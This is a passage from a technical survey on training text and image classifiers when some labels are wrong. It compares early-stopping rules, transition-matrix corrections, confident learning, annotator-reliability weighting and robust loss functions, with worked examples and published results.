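The count falls at first as the model learns the common patterns. It rises again when the model begins to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions on other examples. In an image experiment, predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled examples became unstable for a time after this point. The rule can be applied without knowing which labels are wrong.

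In most of the tests, the model that Label Wave chose was within 1 point of the best model in the whole run. The tests covered noise rates from 10% to 80%, several networks and seven image datasets. On the only text dataset, a collection of news postings, the chosen model scored 42.1%, against 42.6% for the best model. The next table compares Label Wave with ordinary validation on CIFAR-10, with 40% uniform label errors and cross-entropy loss.

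| Stopping method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% of the training data held out | 80.3 |
| 10% held out | 79.9 |
| 20% held out | 78.9 |
| 30% held out | 77.4 |
| Label Wave, nothing held out | 81.6 |

The scores fall as the validation set grows, so the loss of training data outweighs the gain in precision. A developer could recover part of that loss by using a small validation set to find the right number of epochs, then retraining on all the data for that many epochs.

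It is unclear whether Label Wave works when fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning often lasts only three or four epochs, so the developer would have to count changed predictions every few hundred steps. The rule also assumes that fitting wrong labels makes the model's predictions change more often. If a keyword rule produced the wrong labels, the model can learn them smoothly alongside the correct ones, and the count may never rise.

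A simpler option is to fix the number of epochs in advance. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* that using one number for the whole network is a compromise, because wrong labels damage the later layers sooner. To show this, they trained an image network on noisy labels for various numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to a certain depth, and retrained the rest on clean labels. The final accuracy measures the quality of the frozen layers. When they froze the network to a greater depth, accuracy peaked after fewer epochs of noisy training and fell further afterwards.

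Their remedy, progressive early stopping, first trains the whole network for 25 epochs. It then freezes most of the network, resets the later layers and trains those for 7 epochs, and finally resets the last layer and trains only that for 5. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9% with 50% uniform errors, and from 60.6% to 62.4% with 45% single-flip errors. Toner and Storkey object that a developer without clean data has no way to choose the number of epochs for each stage.

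Language models may have a similar weakness. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the internal states of models fine-tuned on clean data and on noisy data. The models differed mainly in the layers that hold task-specific information, while their attention patterns, which govern how a model relates words to one another, changed little. This fits the idea of training the later layers for less time. However, the study looked at finished models and did not test any stopping rule. The gain from stopping the later layers early may also be smaller than for an image network that starts from random weights, because pre-training has already given a language model's lower layers most of what they need.

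### What the skipped epochs would have taught

Early stopping treats mislabelled and rare reviews the same way. For example, "Lacks depth" might be wrongly labelled positive, while "Ruined every other thriller for me, and I may never forgive the director" is correctly labelled positive. A model that stops training while it still predicts "negative" for both avoids learning the wrong label but misclassifies the second review. BERT also ignores classes with too few examples during its settling phase, so the epoch with the best validation score may come before the model has learned its smallest classes.

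The validation score can hide this loss because it counts every text equally. Suppose 2% of texts belong to a rare class, and a developer compares two epochs.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common classes | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy on the rare class | 10.0 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy on all texts | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Average of the first two rows | 51.0 | 75.3 |

Early stopping on overall accuracy keeps the model from epoch 3, but epoch 8 is far better by the average accuracy of the two groups. A developer who cares about rare classes can use that average instead, but it needs many more validation examples, because two per cent of a 290-text validation set is about six texts, and some of their labels may be wrong.

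Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, take the opposite approach. They argue that early stopping and the small-loss rule both sacrifice correct but hard examples, and that training should continue long enough to learn them. Their method uses this long training to find the errors, then starts again:

1. Train a network on the full noisy dataset. For each example, note the first epoch at which the network has predicted the recorded label several times in a row.
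2. Stop when all but a small percentage of the examples have reached this point, and delete the ones that have not.
3. Start a new network from scratch on the reduced dataset, and repeat until the deleted share equals the estimated noise rate.

Each network overfits, but the developer uses it only to choose the data for the next one. As the noise rate falls, each new network has a better chance of learning the hard examples before it memorises the wrong labels.

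On images with 40% uniform errors, the method reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.6% and 45.7% for ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues also ranked the 45,000 training examples by learning time. On CIFAR-100 with 40% errors that depended on the image, 92% of the 5,000 examples learned last were mislabelled, compared with 43% of the 5,000 with the highest loss. Reducing the noise rate from 40% to 20% removed only 0.3% of the correct examples on CIFAR-10 with uniform errors, but 8% on CIFAR-100 with errors that depended on the image.

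It is less clear whether Late Stopping saves rare examples. Yuan and colleagues counted the correct examples it kept but did not count the rare ones separately, and they report that it mistakenly deleted some images from rare subclasses. Maini and colleagues found that networks learn small subgroups late, so the 8% of correct examples that Late Stopping lost on CIFAR-100 may include many of the rare ones. It also tends to keep mislabelled images that look like typical members of the wrong class, and keyword rules produce similar errors. Late Stopping took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.3 for co-teaching.

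Training a model past the point where it fits the wrong labels does not always make it less accurate on new examples. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures, mixed with 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks did not, and were most accurate after they had fitted every random label. The results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

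To explain how this is possible, they analysed a simpler kind of model, which compares each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The measure has two parts. One part learns the rule that the examples share, and the other stores the labels of individual examples with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. Their formulas imply three cases:

- If the storing part is weak, the shared part has to bend to fit the wrong labels. Accuracy on new inputs peaks and then falls, so early stopping helps.
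- If the storing part is strong, accuracy improves until the end of training. But this part also absorbs some of the correct labels, so the model learns less of the shared rule than it could.
- At one balance in between, the fully trained model is better than any model in the family at any stopping time.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse random labels and a simple rule, and they do not claim to know how a real network reaches a favourable balance. Small language models can apparently do so in some tasks. The transformers that Du and colleagues trained to add numbers memorised the wrong sums without getting worse at new ones, so early stopping would have gained nothing. BERT fine-tuned on AG-News with 40% uniform errors did need early stopping, since its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.5% when training continued to convergence. A developer can find out which case applies by continuing one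 run well past its best validation score and comparing the early and late models on a carefully labelled test set, with separate scores for common and rare kinds of text.

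## Weights computed from known or estimated error rates

Early stopping ends training on every example at the same time. A developer who knows how often examples of each class are mislabelled can instead change the loss so that training on the noisy labels should produce the same classifier as training on clean ones.

### Re-weighting as a change of distribution

A pollster whose sample has twice as many pensioners as the population gives each pensioner half the usual weight. Importance re-weighting applies the same idea to labels. If 60% of texts of some kind carry the label "positive", but careful annotators would give it to 71% of them, then "positive" is under-represented and each such label should count for more. The weight of a text x with recorded label y is

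w(x, y) = P_clean(y | x) / P_noisy(y | x)

Averaging w × loss over the noisy data gives the average loss over clean data, because multiplying by w replaces each label's probability in the noisy data with its probability in the clean data. The texts need no adjustment, since label errors do not change them.

The clean probabilities are unknown, but Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, derived them for two classes from the error rates. Let ρ₊ be the share of truly positive texts recorded as negative, and ρ₋ the share of truly negative texts recorded as positive. Write p for the clean probability that a text is positive and q for the probability that its recorded label is "positive". A positive label can arise from a positive text that kept its label or from a negative text that lost it:

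q = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The weight is p/q for a recorded positive and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for a recorded negative, where p is the probability that the text's true label is positive and q is the probability that its recorded label is positive. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of positives and 10% of negatives, and q is 0.6 for some text. Then p = (0.6 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.714, so a recorded positive gets a weight of 0.714/0.6 = 1.19 and a recorded negative gets 0.286/0.4 = 0.71. Among 100 such texts, the 60 recorded positives count as 71.4 and the 40 recorded negatives as 28.6, which match the numbers expected in clean data. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

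| Noisy probability of "positive" (q) | Clean probability (p) | Weight if recorded positive | Weight if recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

With unlimited data, the weights change the predicted class only where q is between 0.45 and 0.50. In that range, "negative" is the more common recorded label, but "positive" is more often correct. If both classes had the same error rate, the range would disappear and the weights could help only by making better use of limited data.

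Liu and Tao proved that the average weighted loss on noisy examples converges to the expected loss on clean data, for every classifier in the chosen family at once. The result holds for any loss designed for ordinary classification, and the gap typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. It has four conditions:

- Errors depend only on the true class.
- ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to less than 1.
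- The weighted loss has an upper limit, and the family of classifiers is not too flexible for the amount of data.
- The estimates of q and of the error rates are accurate.

A network that can fit any set of labels does not meet the flexibility condition, so the theorem does not cover training that continues until the network memorises the labels.

q is also hard to estimate accurately. Liu and Tao found that a simple probabilistic classifier estimated it poorly, and preferred a method that estimates ratios of probabilities directly. A network that has memorised its training set estimates q even less accurately, because it gives every recorded label a probability near 1. In the example above, every recorded positive would then get a weight of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, whether or not the label was correct. The estimate of q for a text should therefore come from a model that was not trained on that text.

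### Backward and forward correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proposes two corrections that use the transition matrix T and work for any number of classes. Both require T to be invertible.

Backward correction computes the loss for every possible label, multiplies this list by the inverse of T, and uses the entry for the recorded label. Write ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the losses that the labels "positive" and "negative" would give. With the error rates above, the corrected losses are

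recorded positive: 1.29ℓ₊ − 0.29ℓ₋

recorded negative: 1.14ℓ₋ − 0.14ℓ₊

A truly positive text gets the first of these with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the average is exactly ℓ₊, so the correction is right on average for any loss. But as the model's probability of "positive" approaches 1 for a text recorded as positive, ℓ₋ grows without limit and the corrected loss falls below zero without limit, so training then favours memorising the recorded label.

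Forward correction changes the prediction instead. The model outputs a clean probability p, the program converts it to the noisy probability 0.1 + 0.7p, and cross-entropy compares that with the recorded label. At test time the developer drops the conversion and uses p. Patrini and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model that minimises this loss on noisy data also minimises ordinary cross-entropy on clean data.

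The two corrections treat individual examples very differently. The table gives the gradient on the "positive" score for the three film reviews from the first section, all of which have the recorded label "positive".

| Review | Model's probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| "Lacks depth" (mislabelled) | 0.03 | −0.97 | −1.26 | −0.17 |
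| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." (rare) | 0.05 | −0.95 | −1.24 | −0.25 |

Backward correction enlarges the gradient from every recorded positive, including the mislabelled one, and relies on similar texts recorded as negative to cancel the excess. This works for common kinds of text but not for a text with no near neighbours. Forward correction shrinks the gradient from both surprising reviews. With two classes, its gradient is a constant (0.7 here) times the importance-weighted gradient, with weights computed from the model's current predictions. So it cuts the influence of "Lacks depth" by 83% and that of the correctly labelled thriller review by 74%.

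Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on IMDB reviews, with 40% of the labels wrong in one class and 5% in the other. They trained the networks for 50 epochs without pre-training.

| Loss and labels | Accuracy, word-vector network | Accuracy, network that reads word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no planted errors | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Cross-entropy, planted errors | 58.1 | 71.4 |
| Backward, true matrix | 82.1 | 83.6 |
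| Backward, estimated matrix | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Forward, true matrix | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 73.0 | 84.2 |

The corrections changed accuracy by less than 1 point when the higher error rate was 10% instead of 40%. Forward correction usually did better than backward correction in their image and text experiments. They attribute this to backward correction's matrix inversion or to how sharply it reshapes the loss. The large gains at 40% were measured against long training without pre-training. In the 2022 BERT comparison by Zhu and colleagues, even correction with the true matrix scored less than 4 points above early stopping alone.

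### Learning the conversion as a noise layer

During training, a noise layer learns to convert clean label probabilities into noisy ones. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (Jindal, Pressel and colleagues, 2019) adds one to a small convolutional network, which detects short word patterns. The layer multiplies the network's probabilities by a square matrix and applies a softmax. The network and the noise layer train together on the noisy labels, and the developer removes the layer before using the network as a classifier.

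The loss does not force the layer to absorb the errors, since the classifier could fit them itself and leave the layer unchanged. Jindal and colleagues therefore started the layer as a scaled identity matrix, which changes little, and added a penalty on large entries that spreads weight away from the diagonal. On TREC, a set of questions in six classes, with 40% uniform errors, accuracy was 67.3% without the layer, 68.5% with an unpenalised layer and 84.9% with a penalised one. On AG-News with 70% errors, the penalised layer raised accuracy from 59.9% to 89.8%. All these runs used early stopping on noisy validation labels.

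To see where the improvement came from, Jindal and colleagues trained a new classifier, with correct labels, on each network's internal representations of the AG-News texts. The classifier scored 79.2% on representations from the plain network and 89.4% on those from the network with the layer. So the wrong labels had damaged the plain network's representations of the texts as well as its final predictions.

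Initialising the layer with the true transition matrix often lowered accuracy. On TREC, accuracy was 25.9% with 40% label errors and only 50.9% with clean labels. Jindal and colleagues concluded that exact knowledge of the errors is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is more likely that the true matrix is only the wrong setting for a layer of this form, which applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. With six classes and an unscaled identity matrix, a prediction of 100% comes out as 35%. Multiplying the identity by six raises this to 99%, and scaling by the number of classes also worked best in their tests.

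### Estimating the matrix from near-certain examples

A developer seldom knows the error rates. If a text is certainly positive, however, the only way it can carry a negative label is by mistake, so its noisy probability of "negative" equals ρ₊. Patrini and colleagues use this in three steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For each class, find the text to which the network gives the highest probability of that class. The texts need no labels.
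3. Read off the network's probabilities for all classes on that text, and use them as that class's row of T.

Liu and Tao estimate their two rates in the same way, from the lowest noisy probability of each label. In practice, Patrini and colleagues chose the text at the 97th percentile instead of the most extreme one. The estimate was good enough on IMDB but failed on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, when 60% of the labels were wrong. Forward correction scored 68.4% with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimated one, below the 17.1% of ordinary training. Patrini and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images. The estimate can also fail for a different reason when the network is overconfident, because probabilities near 1 imply that there are almost no errors.

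Researchers are still looking for estimates that need weaker assumptions. *DELTA* (2025) searches among the matrices that explain the noisy labels for the one with the smallest determinant. For two classes the determinant is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so this selects the highest error rates that the data allow. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a separate model on examples that look correctly labelled and uses its predictions in place of the true labels.

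### Estimating the matrix from a trusted set

If a project has carefully checked some of its labels and kept the original ones, it can count how often each class received each label. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) estimate these rates without the original labels. They train a network on the noisy data and apply it to the trusted texts. They average its predicted probabilities over the trusted texts of class i to get row i of the matrix. They then train a second network with forward correction on the noisy examples and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted ones.

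Averaging probabilities makes better use of a small trusted set than counting the network's top predictions. If the network gives 70% to "sport" and 30% to "business" on every sports story, counting records no errors, while averaging gives the right rates.

The table shows results when 5% of the training data is trusted, which is about 390 reviews for SST-2. Each figure is the test error averaged over noise levels from 0% to 100%.

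| Dataset and errors | Trusted examples only | No correction | Forward, matrix from near-certain examples | Matrix from trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, uniform | 45.4 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| SST-2, single-flip | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 |
| IMDB, single-flip | 36.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, single-flip | 35.9 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 15.8 |

The averages exaggerate the benefit for a typical project because they include noise levels at which most labels are wrong, where no method without trusted examples could tell which label was true. With uniform errors on SST-2, the gain was about 3 points. The estimated matrix was close to the best possible, since replacing it with the true matrix on CIFAR-100 improved the average error by only 0.96 points.

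### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates the matrix without trusted labels and also names the examples it considers mislabelled. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a model that has seen the example's label.
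2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and choose the most probable. Count the example in a table, under its recorded label and the chosen class. Skip it if no class qualifies.
4. Scale each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of examples with that recorded label.
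5. Divide each column by its total to get the transition probabilities.
6. Remove the examples whose chosen class differs from their label, and train on the rest. Give each class a weight that makes up for the examples it lost.

Suppose 1,000 reviews carry the label "positive" and 1,000 "negative", and steps 2 and 3 produce the counts below.

| Recorded label | Chosen class positive | Chosen class negative | Skipped | Scaled positive | Scaled negative |
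|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 850 | 50 | 100 | 944 | 56 |
| Negative | 120 | 680 | 200 | 150 | 850 |

The estimated number of true positives is 944 + 150 = 1,094, of which 150 carry the wrong label, so ρ₊ is about 14%. The rate for negatives is 56/906, or about 6%. Thresholds differ by class because a model is often more confident about common classes. A fixed cut-off, or taking the most probable class, would assign too many examples to those classes.

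Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the procedure finds exactly the mislabelled examples. The proof assumes that errors depend only on the class, and that each label is more likely for examples of its own class than for examples of any other class. It also assumes that no example reaches the thresholds of two classes, and that the model's mistakes never move a probability across its threshold. Real models do not meet the last condition. On CIFAR-10 images with 20% planted errors, the method found 86% of the errors, but a third of the images it flagged had correct labels. Even so, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 91.1%. The 2021 benchmark audit by Northcutt and colleagues used the same counting step to choose items for human review.

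Their text experiment used Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars. A simple classifier trained for 50 epochs scored 84.4% when trained on all of the data and 90.1% after confident learning had removed about a quarter of it. Two features of the experiment make this gain look larger than a normal project would see. The natural noise rate was probably under 4%, so Northcutt and colleagues chose about a quarter of the million training reviews from examples that the method had already flagged in the full dataset. The test ratings were also the customers' own, uncorrected.

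The most suspicious examples included several sarcastic reviews with correct labels. For instance, the method classified the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" as positive. Northcutt and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifier, which ignores most of the word order. A better language model would probably recognise the sarcasm, but any classifier will confidently misclassify some correctly labelled examples, and step 6 deletes them.

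### A reliability for each annotator

Error rates often vary more between annotators than between classes. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method estimates a transition matrix for each annotator by comparing the labels that several people gave to the same items. It then produces one label per item for training. The method cannot work when each item has only one label, as is usual on a tight budget.

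Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn the reliability of each annotator while fine-tuning a language model, and need only a record of who labelled what. They assume that annotator i either labels as the model would, with probability β_i, or guesses evenly among the K classes:

P(recorded label y) = β_i p_y + (1 − β_i)/K

Training minimises minus the logarithm of this probability and adjusts the model and every β_i together. Differentiating it shows that the method is a form of re-weighting. The gradient is the usual one, multiplied by

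β_i p_y / (β_i p_y + (1 − β_i)/K)

which is the probability that the label was not a guess. Consider the thriller review again, with a model probability of 0.05 for its correct label. If the annotator has a reliability of 0.9, its weight is 0.47. If the reliability is 0.1, the weight is 0.01. Knowing the annotator therefore provides what a single loss value cannot, a reason to trust one surprising label more than another.

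Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, an openly available language model, on four datasets with real crowd labels. The table gives test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter version, averaged over three seeds. "One label" means each text kept only one annotation.

| Dataset | Ordinary, one label | REALM, one label | Ordinary, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM, all labels | Correct labels |
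|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Film review sentences | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points on the first three datasets, winning all 12 comparisons across two model sizes and both labelling regimes. It made no difference on the Reddit comments, whose trained annotators were about equally good. Most projects would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers built each training pool only from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels.

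REALM also did better than ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons on multiple-choice questions with three simulated annotators, by 5 points on average. The largest gain, from 26.3% to 76.5%, came on a two-choice dataset where two of the three annotators were right only 10% of the time. On a two-choice question, such annotators are far worse than random guessing, though the paper calls them "near-random". About 63% of the training labels were wrong, so ordinary training taught the model to choose the wrong answer.

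With three simulated annotators, the learned reliabilities ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 cases that the paper reports. With five or ten annotators the order was mostly right, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 1 with the true order (1 is a perfect match). The values themselves are less accurate. On questions with three or more choices, estimates of a true reliability of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but estimates of a true 0.5 ranged from 0.33 to 0.82. With two choices the method cannot easily distinguish guessing from knowledge, and it estimated 0.28 for the best annotator. The method also helps little when one language model has labelled everything, because there is only one reliability to learn and no other annotator to compare it with.

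### When errors depend on the text

All of these methods assume that errors depend only on the class or on the annotator. Evidence from images contradicts this. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical test to show that errors in a real dataset are unlikely to depend on class alone. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reached the same conclusion for human labels of the CIFAR-100 photographs, although the assumption was acceptable for about 50 of the 100 classes. The assumption is also false for text labelled by keyword rules, because the errors depend on which words the text contains.

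The earlier example, in which annotators mislabel 20% of positives and 10% of negatives on average, can show how this affects a rare subgroup. Suppose a few kinds of review have different error rates, and the model has learned exactly how often each kind is labelled positive.

| Kind of review | Correct label | Share recorded as positive | Clean probability by the formula | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
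|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise, 5% mislabelled | positive | 95% | 121% | positive | positive |
| Praise phrased as complaint, 60% mislabelled | positive | 40% | 43% | negative | negative |
| Complaint phrased as praise, 48% mislabelled | negative | 48% | 54% | negative | positive |

For praise phrased as complaint, the right weights would be 2.5 for recorded positives and 0 for recorded negatives. The formula gives 1.07 and 0.95, so the wrongly labelled examples keep nearly all of their influence. For complaints phrased as praise, the correction turns a right prediction into a wrong one. For plain praise, the formula gives a probability outside the range 0 to 1 and a weight of −4.3 for the few recorded negatives, so a program has to set negative weights to zero.

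The same variation biases the estimates. Annotators find near-certain examples easiest, so a method that estimates ρ₊ from plain praise would get 5% instead of 20% and correct too little everywhere else. A trusted set gives the right class average, but that average still doesn't show the subgroup's own error rate.

Few experiments test label errors that depend on the individual example. Jindal and colleagues describe one of their tests as "instance-dependent", but they only gave each class a different error rate, which a transition matrix can represent. Ghiasvand and colleagues tried errors that were completely predictable from the annotator and the true answer, but none that depended on the wording. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer by labelling CIFAR-10 images with a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time, so the errors depended on the image. With 1% of the data trusted,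 their correction lowered the test error only from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, it lowered the error from 25.9% to 19.2%, but a method that used the trusted images to relabel the others reached 17.8%.

A developer could estimate a separate error rate for each subgroup whose labels look doubtful. Measuring a 60% error rate to within 10 points takes about 90 checked examples from that subgroup. If the subgroup is praise phrased as complaint, for example, the developer can also train on those 90 examples directly, and BERT needed only about 25 to 100 examples to learn a new class of names.

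## Loss functions that discount labels the model finds unlikely

Unlike corrections based on a transition matrix, robust losses don't require an estimate of how often annotators mislabel each class. They replace cross-entropy with another formula, which is the same for every example and contains no explicit weights. Most of them still re-weight examples, because their gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a number that depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded label.

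### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss with one adjustable setting. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where the developer chooses q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into −log p, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is called mean absolute error because it is proportional to the total absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label.

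The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. The derivative of the new loss is −p^(q−1), which equals p^q × (−1/p). The calculation from p back to the model's parameters is the same for both losses, so the gradient of the new loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a hidden weight, p^q.

| Model's probability of the recorded label | Factor for q = 0.7 | Factor for mean absolute error (q = 1) |
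|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The next table applies the factors to the three film reviews, all recorded as positive. It gives the gradient on the "positive" score.

| Review | p | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...under-appreciated little gem..." | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| "Lacks depth" (mislabelled) | 0.03 | −0.97 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
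| "Ruined every other thriller for me..." (rare) | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

With q = 0.7, the loss cuts the influence of the mislabelled review by 91% and that of the rare one by 88%. No value of q treats the two very differently, because the factor depends only on p, which is nearly the same for both.

The discount works only because networks tend to learn the correct pattern first, and so give wrong labels a low probability. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments on photographs, q = 0.7 prevented overfitting at uniform noise rates up to 50%, but on correct labels a higher q slowed learning and lowered accuracy. They also tried holding the loss constant whenever the model gives the label a probability below 0.5, which sets the gradient to zero and so masks those examples.

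### Focal loss

Focal loss does the reverse. Researchers at Facebook designed it in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, with γ often set to 2, so that easy examples count for less. Differentiating as before gives the factor on the cross-entropy gradient:

(1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

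With γ = 2, the factor is about 0.001 for the ordinary review, 1.15 for "Lacks depth" and 1.19 for the thriller review. If a batch holds a hundred reviews as easy as the ordinary one, plus the mislabelled "Lacks depth", then "Lacks depth" supplies about a third of the total gradient on the scores under cross-entropy. It supplies more than 99% under focal loss and about 4% under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7. Focal loss therefore suits people who trust their labels and want the model to learn rare cases, but it also makes the model learn wrong labels faster.

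### Why a symmetric loss keeps the same best classifier

In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) gave the theoretical case for mean absolute error. They call a loss symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error is symmetric because the sum of 1 − p_k over the classes, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, is always K − 1. The sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

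Suppose the errors are uniform with noise rate ε, and write L_k for the loss that label k would give on a text whose correct label is y. The expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ε)L_y + [ε/(K − 1)] × (C − L_y)

because the losses of the wrong labels add up to C − L_y. Averaging over all texts, with R for the average loss on correct labels, gives

noisy loss = εC/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)] × R

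The first term is the same for every classifier. The bracket is positive when ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones. Accuracy on a noisy validation set is likewise a linear function of accuracy on correct labels. Generalised cross-entropy satisfies the condition only approximately. For q = 0.7, the sum of its losses over two classes varies between 1.10 and 1.43.

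The proof concerns the average loss over unlimited data. A network that can fit every example in a finite training set can reach a mean absolute error of zero by predicting every recorded label, including the wrong ones. In practice, the small gradients from labels the model finds unlikely delay this, but the theorem doesn't cover that effect. In theory, cross-entropy can also identify the correct class under uniform errors, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it learns the noisy label probabilities, and the correct class still has the highest one.

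Ghosh and colleagues extended the guarantee to errors that depend on the class, provided that some classifier has zero loss on correct labels and the correct label remains the most common in each class. If the noise rate varies from text to text, it must stay below (K − 1)/K for every text. In a two-class task this limit is 50%, so a subgroup with 60% wrong labels, like the praise phrased as complaint in the last section, breaks the condition.

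### Why mean absolute error underfits

The gradient of mean absolute error on the score of the recorded class is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that class, so it is close to zero whenever p is. At the start of training, p is about 1/K for K classes. In a task with 100 classes, each example therefore starts with about a hundredth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. Under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, it starts with about a twenty-fifth.

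Zhang and Sabuncu compared mean absolute error with cross-entropy on correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100. The network trained with mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while the one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few epochs, which leaves less time to recover from a slow start.

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to keep the robustness without the slow start. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute the underfitting to using softmax with generalised cross-entropy, which makes the loss non-convex in the scores, so training can stall far from the best solution. They replace softmax with a conversion from scores to probabilities that depends on q, which makes the loss convex, and report faster convergence and better-calibrated probabilities.

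Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, subtract from any loss its average over all possible labels, which always leaves a symmetric loss. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives

−z_y + (1/K) Σ_k z_k

where z_k is the raw score for class k and y is the recorded label. They prove that this is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. Its gradient on the recorded class is −(1 − 1/K) for every example, or −0.5 for each of the three reviews. The wrong label and the rare one lose no influence relative to the ordinary review, and correct labels outvote wrong ones because they are more numerous and never stop pushing. The drawback is that the loss has no lower limit, so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, has to keep the scores from growing. Their tests on photographs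 put blends of this loss and mean absolute error on a par with earlier robust losses.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately make the gradient vanish in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*. They adapt CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, by applying softmax twice before computing cross-entropy. They prove that the gradient falls to zero when the model is nearly certain of a class other than the recorded one. They reason that CLIP is accurate enough before adaptation that the recorded label is probably wrong in such cases. This argument is weakest for unusual images, on which the pre-trained model may be confidently mistaken.

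### Smoothed and bootstrapped labels

Another group of methods keeps cross-entropy and changes the label. Under label smoothing, the program takes a share s of the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The gradient on the score of class k becomes

p_k − [(1 − s) r_k + s/K]

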